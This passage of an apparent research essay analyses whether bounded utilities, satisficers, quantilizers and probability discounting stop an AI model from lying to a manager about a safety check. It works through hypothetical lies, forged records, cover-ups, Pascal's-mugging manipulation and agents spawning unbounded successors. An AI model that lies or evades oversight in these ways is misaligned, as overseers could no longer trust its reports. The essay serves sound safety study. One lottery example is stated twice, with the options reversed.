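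The inequality shows that becoming a maximiser is adequate whenever staying a satisficer is, but it doesn't show that the AI would prefer to become one. An AI that can reach 9 either way is indifferent. The word "want" in the title is justified only if there is a case in which staying a satisficer isn't good enough, and one of the comments on Armstrong's post provides such a case.

Sally, a satisficer with a target expected utility of 9, is on a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, she can take 9 paperclips or refuse them and receive 10. As a satisficer she would accept the 9, so her expected utility before the toss is 8.5, the average of 8 and 9. As a maximiser she would hold out for 10, which would raise her expected utility to 9. She can therefore reach her target only by rewriting herself as a maximiser before the toss.

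The example depends on Sally judging each move separately. If she could choose a whole strategy before the toss and stick to it, she would plan to refuse the 9 paperclips and wouldn't need to rewrite herself, but in this game that would make her behave exactly like a maximiser.

The result is different if Sally's utility function is capped at min(V, 9). Paperclips beyond the ninth then add nothing, so her expected utility is 8.5 whether or not she holds out for ten. She would also be wary of being replaced by a maximiser. Another commenter considers a 10^−100 chance of 10^101 paperclips. The expected number is 10, so the gamble meets a target set on expected utility, and a maximiser would prefer it to a certain 9. With the cap, the gamble is worth almost nothing. Armstrong's argument doesn't apply to the capped agent because it is already a maximiser, of a bounded function. Like other bounded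 maximisers, it still tries to make success ever more certain.

Armstrong points out in the comments that if a satisficer had to keep its expected utility from ever falling below the target again, it would blind itself or switch itself off once it reached the target. Its estimate can't fall without new information. In the safety check, a model that was confident enough of the project's success would therefore have a reason not to open the log.

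How much Armstrong's argument matters for honesty depends on what the AI can do. A model that is answering a manager's question can't rewrite itself, and four ordinary replies are easier to find than a plan to build another AI. But an agent that can train or instruct other models could tell one to get the project approved by any means, and that model might keep working after the result was good enough for the satisficer. The agent could give this instruction, or change its own code, without lying, so a filter on its statements wouldn't stop it. It would also have to pass its honesty rule on to any system it creates or directs, as Nayebi requires for sub-agents.

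### Aiming for a range

In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) design agents that aim for a range of results. The user chooses some metrics and an aspiration set, which contains every acceptable combination of expected totals. For example, the set might require ten pieces of fruit, in any mixture of apples and oranges, for at most €1 each. The agent never adds the metrics into a single score to maximise.

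To keep the expected total inside the set, the agent passes a smaller goal from each step to the next. Suppose there is one metric, and its expected total should be between 6 and 7. Action A can lead to expected totals between 0 and 5, depending on what the agent does later, and action B to totals between 8 and 10. Neither range includes 6 to 7, so for each action the agent shifts the target interval the shortest distance that makes it fit, which gives 4 to 5 for A and 8 to 9 for B. It then picks A or B with equal probability, because the average of those two intervals is 6 to 7.

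Suppose the agent picks B. The action adds 2 at once and then leads, with equal probability, to a poor state that allows further totals of 4–7 or a good state that allows 8–9. The middle of the agent's interval for B, 8.5, is a quarter of the way up B's range, so the agent aims a quarter of the way up the new state's range, at 4.75 or 8.25. In the poor state, an interval of the same width fits, from 4.25 to 5.25. In the good state, it would extend below 8, so the agent shrinks it to 8–8.5. On average, including the 2 already gained, the total is now between 8.125 and 8.875, which is within the original interval of 8–9. The agent repeats the procedure until the task ends. With several metrics, the intervals become many-sided shapes, but the steps are the same.

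Many actions are compatible with the same aspiration, and Dima and colleagues use this freedom for safety. The agent can pick any action as its first candidate, then mix in others to bring the average back into range, giving the first candidate as much probability as possible. It could favour candidates that make the total less variable, that resemble a default policy learned from people, or that keep it out of positions from which it could make the future very unpredictable. Dima and colleagues advise against maximising any of these criteria and prefer using them to bias a random choice.

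Honesty could be one of these criteria, but it would rank below the target. If the aspiration were an expected value of exactly 6.8, the agent would have to lie at least one time in seven, however strongly the criterion favoured honesty, because only lies bring the average above 6.6. It could keep to that minimum by forging the record once and making the honest offer the other six times, since (6 × 6.6 + 8)/7 = 6.8.

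It is better to put honesty in the aspiration set itself. Dima and colleagues show that a metric can be the probability of an event, so the user could ask for at least a 65% chance that the project goes ahead and at most a 1% chance of a lie. Offering to run the check meets both conditions. A 68% chance would be impossible under the same limit on lies, since the best mixture of replies gives 0.99 × 66% + 0.01 × 80%, or about 66.1%. The algorithm can start only from a feasible aspiration, so the conflict shows up before the agent says anything to the manager. Setting the limit on lies to zero gives honesty priority over the project's chances.

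The upper end of the range also removes the reward for continual improvement. An agent that aims for 6–7 has no reason to seek an expected total of 10. But it may have to choose worse actions on purpose to bring its average down, as with action A above, and an honest agent would need to be open about that. The method also needs a model of the environment with a finite number of states, none of which can recur, and the probability of every transition. Dima and colleagues report that preliminary experiments with a single metric suggest learning could replace such a model, but neither those experiments nor an environment modelled this way is much like a conversation with a manager.

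### Quantilizers

A quantilizer limits optimisation without needing a target. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed it in *Quantilizers* (2016). As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, the agent starts from a baseline that gives each action a probability, such as how likely a person would be to take it. The agent ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction *q* of the baseline and picks from that fraction at random. With *q* = 1 it copies the baseline. As *q* shrinks towards zero, it approaches a maximiser that can choose only actions that have some probability under the baseline.

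Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives the definition from which the bound follows. Let D(*a*) be the baseline's probability of action *a* and Q(*a*) the quantilizer's. Actions below the cut-off have Q(*a*) = 0. Those above it keep their relative probabilities, but these now have to add up to 1 instead of *q*, so Q(*a*) = D(*a*)/*q*. An action on the boundary gets whatever probability remains, which is no more than D(*a*)/*q*. For every action, then,

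Q(*a*) ≤ D(*a*)/*q*

Adding this up over all the actions that are lies gives

Q(lie) ≤ D(lie)/*q*

If the baseline lies in one of every 1,000 replies and *q* = 0.01, the quantilizer lies at most 0.001/0.01 = 10% of the time. For example, suppose 100 of 100,000 baseline replies are lies. The top 1% contains 1,000 replies, so even if all 100 lies rank there, they make up only 10% of it.

The bound doesn't depend on the value of the project, because a larger *x* can move lies up the ranking but can't make them more common in the baseline. A model with a linear outcome drive and *h* = 2 always tells the false "yes" when *x* exceeds 20, whereas this quantilizer lies at most a tenth of the time at any *x*, even with no honesty drive.

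A limit of one lie in ten is still far too high. Raising *q* to 0.1 would cut it to one in 100 but weaken the optimisation. If *q* is no larger than the baseline's rate of lying, the limit is 100%, so the quantilizer might lie every time.

The same derivation works for any cost that is never negative. MIRI reports that a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 has an expected cost at most 10 times the baseline's, and one with *q* = 0.01 at most 100 times, and that no other strategy with the same guarantee achieves more expected utility. A commenter on the forum post *Explained simply quantilizers* considers this optimality result the important part. If developers can specify a safe policy but know only that the costs are never negative, they may as well quantilize. Developers therefore don't have to define lying, because the bound applies to any form of deception, including kinds nobody has thought of,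 provided it is rare under the baseline.

It also offers a reply to Armstrong. MIRI points out that building a maximiser isn't necessarily a good way to quantilize, even though it may be a good way to reach a target. If the baseline would build a maximiser only once in a million choices, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 would build one at most once in 10,000.

### Quantilizing over many steps

The bound weakens quickly over a long project. Suppose the baseline's chance of lying is 0.1% at every step, whatever has happened before. An agent that quantilizes each step separately with *q* = 0.01 could have up to a 10% chance of lying at each one. Its chance of lying at least once in *n* steps can therefore be as high as 1 − 0.9^*n*.

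Alternatively, the agent could rank complete plans and quantilize once. The bound then applies to the baseline's chance of lying anywhere in the plan. The table uses *q* = 0.1 for this method because with *q* = 0.01 the bound would already be close to 100% for a ten-step plan.

| Steps | Baseline's chance of at least one lie | Limit when quantilizing each step (*q* = 0.01) | Limit when quantilizing the whole plan (*q* = 0.1) |
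|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 10% | 1% |
| 10 | 1% | 65% | 10% |
| 100 | 9.5% | over 99.99% | 95% |

The difference is clearer for deceptions that take several steps, such as a cover-up that needs three false answers in a row. The baseline produces all three with a probability of 0.001³, or one in a billion. Quantilizing each step with *q* = 0.01 could multiply that by 100 three times, to one in 1,000. Quantilizing the whole plan with the same *q* could multiply it by 100 only once, to one in 10 million. But it also optimises much less, since the agent picks from the best hundredth of complete plans instead of the best hundredth of actions at every step.

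*Quantilal control for finite MDPs* studies how to compute such policies in a Markov decision process, a model in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. The method adds an unknown penalty to the reward and limits the penalty's expected size under the baseline. It finds a suitable policy in polynomial time, so this is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimisation. But the method generalises a repeated game in which the penalties in different rounds are independent. Lies often aren't independent, because one false answer about the safety check can make the next necessary.

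### Choosing a trusted baseline

The guarantee depends on how rarely the baseline lies, and that rate can change with the stakes. People who almost never lie about small matters may lie more readily when their jobs are at risk, and Yuan and colleagues found that language models tended to recommend honesty less when it required giving up more. If the baseline lies once in 20 answers when the project is worth a lot of money, the limit on the chance of lying for *q* = 0.01 is 100%. The guarantee therefore holds at high stakes only if the baseline still lies very rarely when the stakes are high.

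A baseline can be unsafe even if it favours no action over another. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) examines quantilizers whose baseline gives every outcome the same probability. If one set of outcomes is large enough to contain several copies of another, then for most utility functions the quantilizer is at least as likely to choose from the larger set. The paper focuses on power because powerful positions keep more outcomes available. A uniform baseline poses a more basic problem for honesty. It would produce lies most of the time, because there are far more false statements than true ones about who ran the check and when.

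The bound also doesn't preserve the baseline's good habits, because it limits how much more common an action can become but not how much rarer. Suppose a trusted engineer mentions relevant doubts in 95% of answers, and the other 5% get more projects approved. The top 1% of answers might then all come from that 5%, and a quantilizer sampling from them would never mention a doubt. A quantilizer is therefore better at preventing rare lies than at keeping a model candid.

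Carey proves a general version of the problem. Hidden value is whatever matters to the developers but is missing from the utility function. If hidden value can only be negative, the quantilizer's guarantee holds. If it can also be positive without limit, only copying the baseline has a guarantee, because great benefits may offset great harms in the baseline's average. Suppose one baseline answer in 1,000 misleads someone and has a hidden value of −1,000, while each of the others has a hidden value of 1. The average is almost exactly zero. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 could give the misleading answer a tenth of the time, which would lower the average to about −99.

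Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with misleading scores, using human play as the baseline. In one, a pinball game, a player can run up points by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Agents trained to maximise the score exploited it in all three tasks and did worse on the true objective than the quantilizers. But the quantilizers did substantially better than simple imitation only in a task about making a simulated one-legged robot hop, and only with *q* = 0.01. In the pinball game, the only one of the three tasks where the theory gives a guarantee, they did somewhat worse than imitation. This may be partly because an agent trained on a sample of human play only approximates a quantilizer.

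### Quantilizing a language model

A language model already assigns a probability to every reply, so it can serve as its own baseline. Developers can approximate quantilizing by drawing *N* replies, scoring them and using the best, a method called best-of-*N*. A lie can be chosen only if at least one of the *N* replies is a lie. With *N* = 100 and an average of one lie per 1,000 replies, the chance of that is 1 − 0.999^100, or 9.5%, which is close to the limit for *q* = 0.01.

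Best-of-*N* is also an efficient way to raise a score. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives the highest expected reward a model can achieve at each distance from its base model, measured by KL divergence, and finds in experiments that best-of-*N* stays close to that optimum. KL divergence is the logarithm of the ratio of a reply's probability under the new model to its probability under the base model, averaged over the new model's replies.

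Developers more often limit this distance with a penalty during training, but a limit on KL divergence is a weaker safeguard against lying than a quantilizer. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 is at a distance of at most ln 100, about 4.6. A model trained from the same base, which lies once in 1,000 replies, could be at that distance and lie in about 75% of its replies. This is possible because the penalty restricts only the average change across all replies, whereas the quantilizer restricts the change for each reply separately.

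Neither satisficing nor limited optimisation protects honesty if the base model is already inclined to lie. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) illustrates this with an exact calculation for five possible outputs, without running a language model. Optimising one flawed score first raised the true reward from the base's 0.3085 to about 0.67, then lowered it to about 0.40 as optimisation pressure increased. With a second flawed score, both optimisation and best-of-*N* lowered the true reward from the start, even while they stayed close to the base, because they increasingly favoured a bad output that the base was already fairly likely to produce.

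*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) tested satisficing on a real language model, but applied the target to safety rather than to the task. It drew 20 replies to each prompt from Zephyr-7B-β, a small open model, and scored their harmlessness with a separate reward model. The prompts came from PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of questions for testing safety. The paper hypothesises that people are usually satisfied with any reply above some level of harmlessness, so a reply only needs to score above a threshold, such as −12, rather than as high as possible. A similar threshold for honesty could serve as the filter in a rule that puts honesty first. But it would be risky to estimate that threshold as the paper suggests, from GPT-4's preferences between replies or from human feedback, because both may favour a persuasive lie.

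An honesty filter works well with a quantilizer. Suppose the baseline lies once in 1,000 replies, and the filter removes nine in ten of those lies and no honest replies. About one in 10,000 of the remaining replies is then a lie. A maximiser choosing from them would still lie whenever a lie ranked highest, but a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 would lie at most about 1% of the time, even if all the remaining lies ranked highest.

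## Does ignoring very small probabilities protect honesty?

Bounded utility functions, targets and quantilizers all restrict how strongly a model pursues valuable outcomes. Small-probability discounting puts no limit on how valuable an outcome can be, but it ignores the least likely ones. Philosophers developed it for gambles in which a tiny chance of an enormous prize outweighs everything else. A user could offer a model such a gamble to persuade it to lie.

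### Pascal's mugging

*Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen, 2022) discusses the best-known case, which Nick Bostrom published in 2009. A stranger asks Pascal for ten livres and promises to use magic to give him a thousand quadrillion extra days of happy life. Pascal thinks this is almost certainly false. But if every extra day is worth as much as the last, even a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of the reward is worth a thousand days, so an expected-utility maximiser pays. If Pascal replies that the chance is smaller, the stranger can promise more, which works unless Pascal's credence falls as fast as the promises grow.

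A similar problem arises in the safety check. Suppose a user tells the model that a false "yes" will save a trillion people in a hidden world. The model assigns this claim a probability of one in a billion and values each life at one unit. If its outcome drive is linear, the expected gain from lying is 1,000 units. Honesty has a weight of only 2, so the model lies.

### The discounting rule

Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in the eighteenth century that we should count very small chances as zero. Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, defends this as something we ought to do however much is at stake, while the philosopher Nicholas Smith argues only that it is permissible. In the simplest version, which Kosonen calls naive discounting, the agent picks a threshold *t*, deletes every outcome less likely than *t*, and scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add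 up to 1:

EUₜ(*a*) = Σ Pr(*o*)·U(*o*) / Σ Pr(*o*)

Both sums run over the outcomes *o* of act *a* that have a probability of at least *t*.

Proposed thresholds vary widely. The naturalist Buffon chose one in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within a day, because reasonable people ignore that risk. Condorcet chose one in 144,768, and Monton about one in 2 quadrillion. With a linear drive and *h* = 2, a lie that shifts the probability by exactly *t* becomes worth telling when *x* exceeds 2/*t*, which is 20,000 for Buffon's threshold and about 4 quadrillion for Monton's.

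Naive discounting needs a change before it can protect honesty. Suppose a false "yes" raises the chance that the manager's project goes ahead from 60% to 60.0000001%, a shift of one in a billion. Neither probability is near a threshold, so the rule ignores nothing, and the model lies once the project is worth more than 2 billion. The rule has to apply to the change in probability that the lie causes. Kosonen describes state discounting, a version that ignores unlikely states of the world instead of unlikely outcomes. The state in which the manager's decision depends on the lie has a probability of one in a billion, so the model ignores it.

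The table uses this version with a threshold of one in a million. The bound is the earlier project curve with a ceiling of 10, which fails the dominance condition.

| Probability shift (δ) | Value at stake (*x*) | No limit | Discounting | Bound | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| one in a billion | 15 | truthful | truthful | truthful | truthful |
| one in a billion | 1 trillion | lie | truthful | truthful | truthful |
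| 10% | 15 | truthful | truthful | truthful | truthful |
| 10% | 1 billion | lie | lie | truthful | truthful |
| 50% | 1 billion | lie | lie | lie | lie |

Ignoring very small probabilities stops Pascal's mugging, but it doesn't rule out a lie that raises the chance that a project worth a billion succeeds by 10 percentage points, because no sensible threshold would exclude a 10% chance.

Adding discounting to the bound makes no difference in any row, because a bounded model already tells the truth whenever δ is below *h*/*R*, which is 20% here. Discounting adds protection only if the threshold *t* is higher than *h*/*R*. If *t* is one in a million, the range *R* would have to exceed 2 million for discounting to add anything.

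A developer might want a range that wide to keep the model sensitive to scale. If each death counts as one unit, up to the whole population of 8 billion, the bound alone prevents only lies that shift the probability of an outcome by less than one in 4 billion. Ignoring very small probabilities raises that threshold to one in a million. In *Bounding the Long Tail*, Razdan recommends combining the two for AI agents and also requires calibrated probabilities. But the model would still lie for a 10-percentage-point better chance of preventing an accident that would kill 100 people, because that gains 10 units.

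### Gradual discounting and trimmed tails

A sharp threshold makes the model's behaviour jump. No stakes justify a lie when the shift is just below one in a million, but stakes of 2 million do when it is just above. A developer could remove the jump by replacing δ with a weight *w*(δ) that shrinks smoothly, so that the model lies when *x* > *h*/*w*(δ). The weight must still reach exactly zero, because a mugger can claim stakes of any size. If *w*(δ) = δ², for example, a one-in-a-billion shift has a weight of 10^−18, and the model lies once *x* exceeds 2 × 10^18. Setting *w*(δ) to δ − *t* above the threshold *t* and to zero below it meets this requirement and removes the jump, although large enough stakes still outweigh honesty at every shift above *t*.

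Tail discounting instead arranges an option's outcomes from worst to best, cuts a slice of probability *t* from each end, and rescales the rest. Kosonen shows that it avoids a mistake in naive discounting. Take a threshold of 3% and two options:

- A gives a 50% chance of $10 and a 1% chance of $100.
- B gives a 49% chance of $10 and a 2% chance of $100.

Suppose lottery A gives a 1% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of $10, while lottery B gives a 2% chance of $100 and a 49% chance of $10. Both otherwise give nothing. B could be made from A by raising one result in a hundred from $10 to $100, so nobody should prefer A. Naive discounting nevertheless ranks A higher, because it deletes the $100 prizes and values A at 0.50/0.99 × 10 = $5.05 and B at 0.49/0.98 × 10 = $5.00. Tail discounting values both at about $5.11 and breaks the tie by ordinary expected utility, which favours B.

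Pruss (2022) proposes trimming extreme utilities instead of deleting them, so that a utility above some cut-off counts as equal to the cut-off. The agent then has a bounded utility function, but the bounds are set separately for each choice. If a very large prize becomes likely enough not to be trimmed, the upper bound rises to include it, so no fixed *h* is greater than every range the model might use.

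Tail discounting can also fail to stop a mugging. If Pascal thinks he has a 1% chance of going to heaven anyway, a thousand quadrillion happy days is no longer an extreme outcome for him, so the rule doesn't discount the stranger's offer. Kosonen suggests comparing each option with a baseline and discounting the tails of the differences. For honesty, the natural baseline is the truthful answer. But baseline versions sometimes fail to prefer an option that has at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value and a better chance of reaching some.

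### Dividing up the possibilities

A threshold also makes the model's choice depend on how finely it divides the possibilities. The forum entry *Pascal's mugging* gives the example of a 1% risk of existential catastrophe per century, which is about one in five billion per minute. An agent with a threshold between those figures takes the risk seriously if it measures it per century but ignores it if it measures it per minute.

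Suppose that a false "yes" creates a 1% chance of an accident, spread evenly across 20,000 possible faults, so that each fault has a one-in-two-million chance of causing one. A model that ignores very small probabilities and considers the faults separately will ignore every one of them. A user who wanted the model to lie could list the lie's dangers separately and describe its benefits as a single outcome.

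Kosonen's first remedy is to treat outcomes of equal value as one outcome. That isn't enough if every accident differs slightly in how bad it is. Kosonen imagines a dart that will hit some point on a board, where every point has a different value and a probability of zero. Tail discounting handles these cases better because it adds up the chances of all outcomes at least as bad as a given one. The chance of an accident at least as bad as the mildest is 1% however many faults are listed, so the rule ignores only the worst accidents, whose combined chance is one in a million.

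State discounting is more problematic because the relevant states may depend on which options the agent compares. In Kosonen's example, a machine picks a number from 1 to 100, and the threshold is 2%.

| Option | Number 1 | Number 2 | Numbers 3–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1,000 | $1,000 | $0 |
| B | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| C | $1,000 | $1 | $1 |

When the agent compares A and B, the numbers 1 and 2 form a single state with a probability of 2%, which is too high to ignore, and it prefers A. When it compares B and C, it ignores the 1% chance of $1,000 and prefers B. When it compares C and A, the numbers 1 and 2 are separate states because C pays differently in each, so it ignores both and prefers C. It therefore prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* (2023) argues that this problem is general. Some gambles consist entirely of unlikely outcomes that nobody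 should ignore, and a procedure for recognising them leads either to fanatical choices or to cycles like this one.

### Many small risks

Ignored risks can add up to a large one. If a million independent events each have a one-in-a-million chance of happening, the chance that at least one happens is

1 − (1 − 10^−6)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%

Suppose an AI model ignores any probability below a threshold set slightly above one in a million. It could tell a million lies, each with a one-in-a-million chance of causing a fatal accident, and ignore the danger every time. Kosonen gives the example of someone who fires into the air above a crowd. The bullet is very unlikely to hit any particular person but will probably hit somebody. The same problem can arise with several agents, as in Kosonen's example of many defence systems that each have a tiny chance of stopping an asteroid. Together they would almost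 certainly succeed, but each operator ignores the small chance that their own system will work and does nothing.

The best reply is to apply the threshold to a whole policy. Smith and Monton both say that an agent should evaluate relevantly similar choices together. *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, a forum post, applies this to seatbelts, which we commit to wearing because of a lifetime risk of about one in 100, rather than deciding again on every trip. This reply suits AI models particularly well, because developers choose one policy for all of a model's conversations and can estimate how many there will be.

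However, small benefits add up too. Suppose a billion conversations each offer an independent one-in-a-billion chance that a lie will bring about something worth a trillion. A policy of lying has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once and an expected gain of a trillion. The lies together weigh only 2 billion, so the model adopts the policy. Muggings mostly don't add up this way because they aren't independent. If there is no hidden world, every user who mentions one is wrong, and hearing the story a billion times barely raises the chance that it is true. A policy-level threshold therefore still excludes the hidden-world story, but it lets back in real but tiny influences on separate projects, which only a bound would limit.

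Someone also has to decide which choices belong to the same policy. A policy could cover one model's answers about safety checks, all its answers, or the answers of every company's models. Kosonen points out that if other agents' choices count, the right action can depend on what distant strangers are deciding, even when our actions don't affect them. Pruss considers accumulation over a long run the biggest objection to discounting and thinks trimming can answer it. That seems right if the agent trims the total value of everything it will ever do, but an agent that trims each choice separately still has the accumulation problem.

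### Leading a discounter into a loss

Discounting very small probabilities violates the independence axiom, because mixing a third possibility into two gambles can push a serious risk in one of them below the threshold. *Probability discounting and money pumps* (Kosonen, 2024) presents this as the main objection to the view.

The thesis gives an example with a threshold of 2%. One ticket has a 99% chance of paying $1 and a 1% chance of losing $1 million. Another has a 98% chance of paying $1 and otherwise pays nothing. An agent using this threshold ignores the 1% chance of loss, so it values the tickets at $0.99 and $0.98 and prefers the first, even though that ticket could ruin it.

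Suppose the dangerous ticket works in two stages. With a probability of 98%, it pays $1 at once. Otherwise the holder faces an even chance of winning $1 or losing $1 million, but may first swap that gamble for nothing. The discounter knows it would swap, since it can't ignore a 50% chance of losing $1 million. Its ticket is therefore equivalent to the one worth $0.98, so it will pay a fraction of a cent to give up the option of swapping. Yet it could have had the same gamble for free by keeping its ticket and declining the swap.

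A discounting model could commit itself to a lie in a similar way. Suppose that before a project starts, the manager offers it a template that will report the check as done whether or not anyone runs it. If the chance that nobody will run the check is below the threshold, the model accepts the template because it is slightly more convenient. If it had waited and learned that nobody ran the check, it might have refused to report it as done.

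A discounter can avoid paying by making a plan and sticking to it, a policy called resolute choice. Kosonen replies that it would then have to accept an even chance of losing $1 million when it could walk away with no gain or loss, which no reasonable plan should require. Developers could instead stop the model from binding itself in advance and make it reconsider each statement when the time comes. This deals with the template, and the fee in the example is tiny anyway. But the discounter would still prefer the dangerous ticket, even if the possible loss were $1 billion. Lowering the threshold makes such losses rarer but doesn't limit their size.

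### Ignoring the reasons not to lie

Small chances can also count against lying. Suppose the project is worth 25, so that a false "yes" gains 2.5, and the lie has a one-in-two-million chance of causing an accident with a value of −10 million, which gives an expected value of −5. Without discounting, the lie has a total value of 2.5 − 5 − 2 = −4.5, and the model tells the truth. If the model ignores probabilities below one in a million, it leaves out the accident, the total rises to 0.5, and the model lies.

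The same applies to a small chance of discovery. Most lies are much more likely than one in a million to come to light, so a low threshold would remove this deterrent only in the rare cases when a model is almost certain that nobody will ever find out.

A one-sided rule solves this problem. The model ignores tiny chances that a lie will turn out better than the truth, but counts tiny chances that the lie will turn out worse. It would therefore ignore a tiny chance that a false "no" would avert a disaster. The rule is deliberately biased towards honesty, so it gives no guidance on choices between two honest actions.

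Related methods, which limit the influence of unlikely moral theories, could remove a model's reason to be honest. Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, imagine a firefighting robot that gives 99% credence to a theory that counts expected lives and 1% to a theory of near-absolute duties. The robot can enter a room on the left, where four people may be trapped, or one on the right, where it can see one person. The left room scores −1 under the first theory and −10,000 under the second, while the right room scores −2 and −1,000. Weighted by credence, the averages are −100.99 for the left and −11.98 for the right, so the robot goes right because of a theory it almost entirely rejects. Szabo and colleagues propose taking the median score or trimming extreme scores before averaging. But if a model avoided lying only because it gave 1% credence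 to an absolute prohibition, taking the median would remove the effect of that prohibition too. Developers who use such methods should give honesty its own weight outside the calculation.

Discounting should also affect only what the model does, not what it believes. Barrington notes that an agent that assigns zero probability to a state will refuse every bet on it, including bets unrelated to the original choice. If the manager asks whether the check could have missed a fault, a model that has rounded a one-in-two-million chance down to zero in its beliefs will say no. The model should say the chance is very small, even if it ignores that chance when deciding what to do.

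### Calibration near the threshold

A model is calibrated if events it gives a 1% probability happen about 1% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Ignoring probabilities below a threshold requires the model to be calibrated near that threshold, where calibration is hardest to achieve. Suppose a story about a trillion lives has a one-in-ten-million chance of being true. A model with a threshold of one in a million should ignore it. If the model overestimates the chance by a factor of 20, it calculates an expected gain of 2 million lives and lies. A user therefore only has to make an unbelievable story seem slightly less absurd. A model that never gave any claim a probability below one in 1,000 would get no protection from the rule.

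Evaluators would struggle to detect such errors. If a model gives each of a million independent events a one-in-a-million chance, and its forecasts are perfectly calibrated, there is a 37% chance that none of the events happens. If the real rate is one in ten million, the chance of seeing none is 90%. Seeing none is therefore weak evidence either way, and evaluators would need many millions of forecasts to tell the two rates apart.

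Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, show how hard it is to estimate very small probabilities even in a controlled setting. They tried to estimate how often small language models would produce a particular token (a word or piece of a word) when given random inputs from a known distribution. They used about 4.3 billion samples per model and distribution to establish the true rates, which lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method was allowed only 65,536 runs of the model. With so few runs, ordinary sampling almost always finds nothing, so it can't distinguish 10^−10 from 10^−20. The best methods sampled inputs that were more likely to produce the token and then corrected for the bias. These methods relied on knowing the input distribution, and a model judging a stranger's story has no known distribution to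 sample from.

Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* uses this difficulty to argue for discounting. Our evidence is often too coarse to give very improbable outcomes a definite probability, which can be a good reason to round their probabilities down to zero. This is persuasive for the mugger's story, where one in a billion and one in a trillion are equally arbitrary guesses, but it doesn't justify ignoring a component failure whose probability engineers have measured at one in two million. A model following a rule based on this argument would have to judge the quality of the evidence as well as the size of the probability.

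*How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (2025) offers a way to resist the mugger within ordinary decision theory. Pascal may discount the promised reward if refusing might bring many similar rewards that nobody has mentioned. Likewise, a hidden world might depend on the model telling the truth. If this is as likely as a hidden world depending on a lie, the probability shift is zero and the model has no reason to lie. But with an unbounded drive and a trillion lives at stake, the two probabilities must match to within two in a trillion, or the difference outweighs *h* = 2.

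## Can a bound be trained into a language model?

The limits described so far are formulas, and developers can't write a formula directly into a language model's motives. They can only show the model examples, score its answers and test what it has learned. Developers control the scores completely and can bound them, but that isn't the same as bounding the trained model's motives.

### Bounding the reward

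In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a prompt, a scoring program gives each answer a reward, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. After training there is no reward, and the model acts on the motives it developed, which may not be bounded even if the reward was.

Developers have a good reason to bound the reward anyway. The scorer is often another trained model with its own flaws, and an extremely high score may mean that an answer has exploited one of them. Clipping replaces any reward above an upper limit with that limit, and any reward below a lower limit with the lower limit. A sigmoid also bounds the reward, but smoothly. It takes *z*, the answer's score minus the score of a reference answer, and gives a reward of 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)).

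| Score relative to the reference (*z*) | Clipped at −3 and 3 | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | −2 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.98 |
| 8 | 3 | 0.9997 |

Without a bound, improving an answer's score from 4 to 8 adds twice as much reward as improving it from 2 to 4. With the sigmoid, the first improvement adds only about a sixth as much as the second, so training does little to push the model toward extreme scores. Some training methods partly undo this by dividing rewards by their spread within each group of answers. If every answer in a group scores between 4 and 8, dividing by the spread magnifies the small differences the sigmoid left.

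A bounded reward helps honesty during training. Suppose the reward for the manager's project runs from 0 to 1 and a judge subtracts 2 for each lie it detects. A detected lie then always lowers the total reward, by the same arithmetic as the dominance condition. But if the judge detects only 40% of lies, the expected penalty is 0.8, and training will reinforce a lie that raises the project's reward from 0 to 1. To prevent this, the penalty has to exceed the reward's range divided by the detection rate, which is 2.5 here. If the reward were unbounded, no finite penalty would be enough.

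However, a bounded reward can also teach an unbounded drive. A developer might repeatedly offer a model two projects and give a reward of 1 for choosing the more valuable one and 0 otherwise. A model with a linear outcome drive would earn every reward, and so would one whose drive always increases with a project's value but stays below a limit, so the reward doesn't determine which drive the model learns. If training produced the linear drive, the model would still lie for a valuable enough project, even though it never received a reward greater than 1.

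A related method makes training risk-averse. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) trained the small models GPT-2 and GPT-J to improve their worst results instead of their average reward, and reported fewer toxic outputs and better overall performance than ordinary training. The objective adapts conditional value at risk, which at a 10% level is the average reward of the worst tenth of outputs. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single model that takes the level of risk aversion as an input, so users can change it without retraining. In both cases the risk aversion describes how developers treat bad outputs, so a model could learn never to write anything toxic and still prefer a small chance of controlling the universe to a comfortable wage.

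### How do current models treat larger prizes?

A better test is to offer the model gambles and see what it chooses. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) did this with models that had not been specially trained to be risk-averse. In one experiment, each gamble was a coin toss that paid either half or one and a half times its expected value, which ranged from $10 to $10 million. The alternative was a guaranteed payment, which they varied to find the amount at which the model switched between the two. The risk premium is how far that amount falls below the gamble's expected value.

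The table compares their approximate results with the premiums that three utility curves would produce, applied to the payoffs alone.

| Chooser | Risk premium at $10 | Risk premium at $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Linear curve | 0% | 0% |
| Logarithmic curve | 13% | 13% |
| CARA curve, α = 0.01 | 1% | 50% |
| Qwen3-8B and Llama 4 Maverick | within 4% of zero | within 4% of zero |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 8% |
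| Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 24% |

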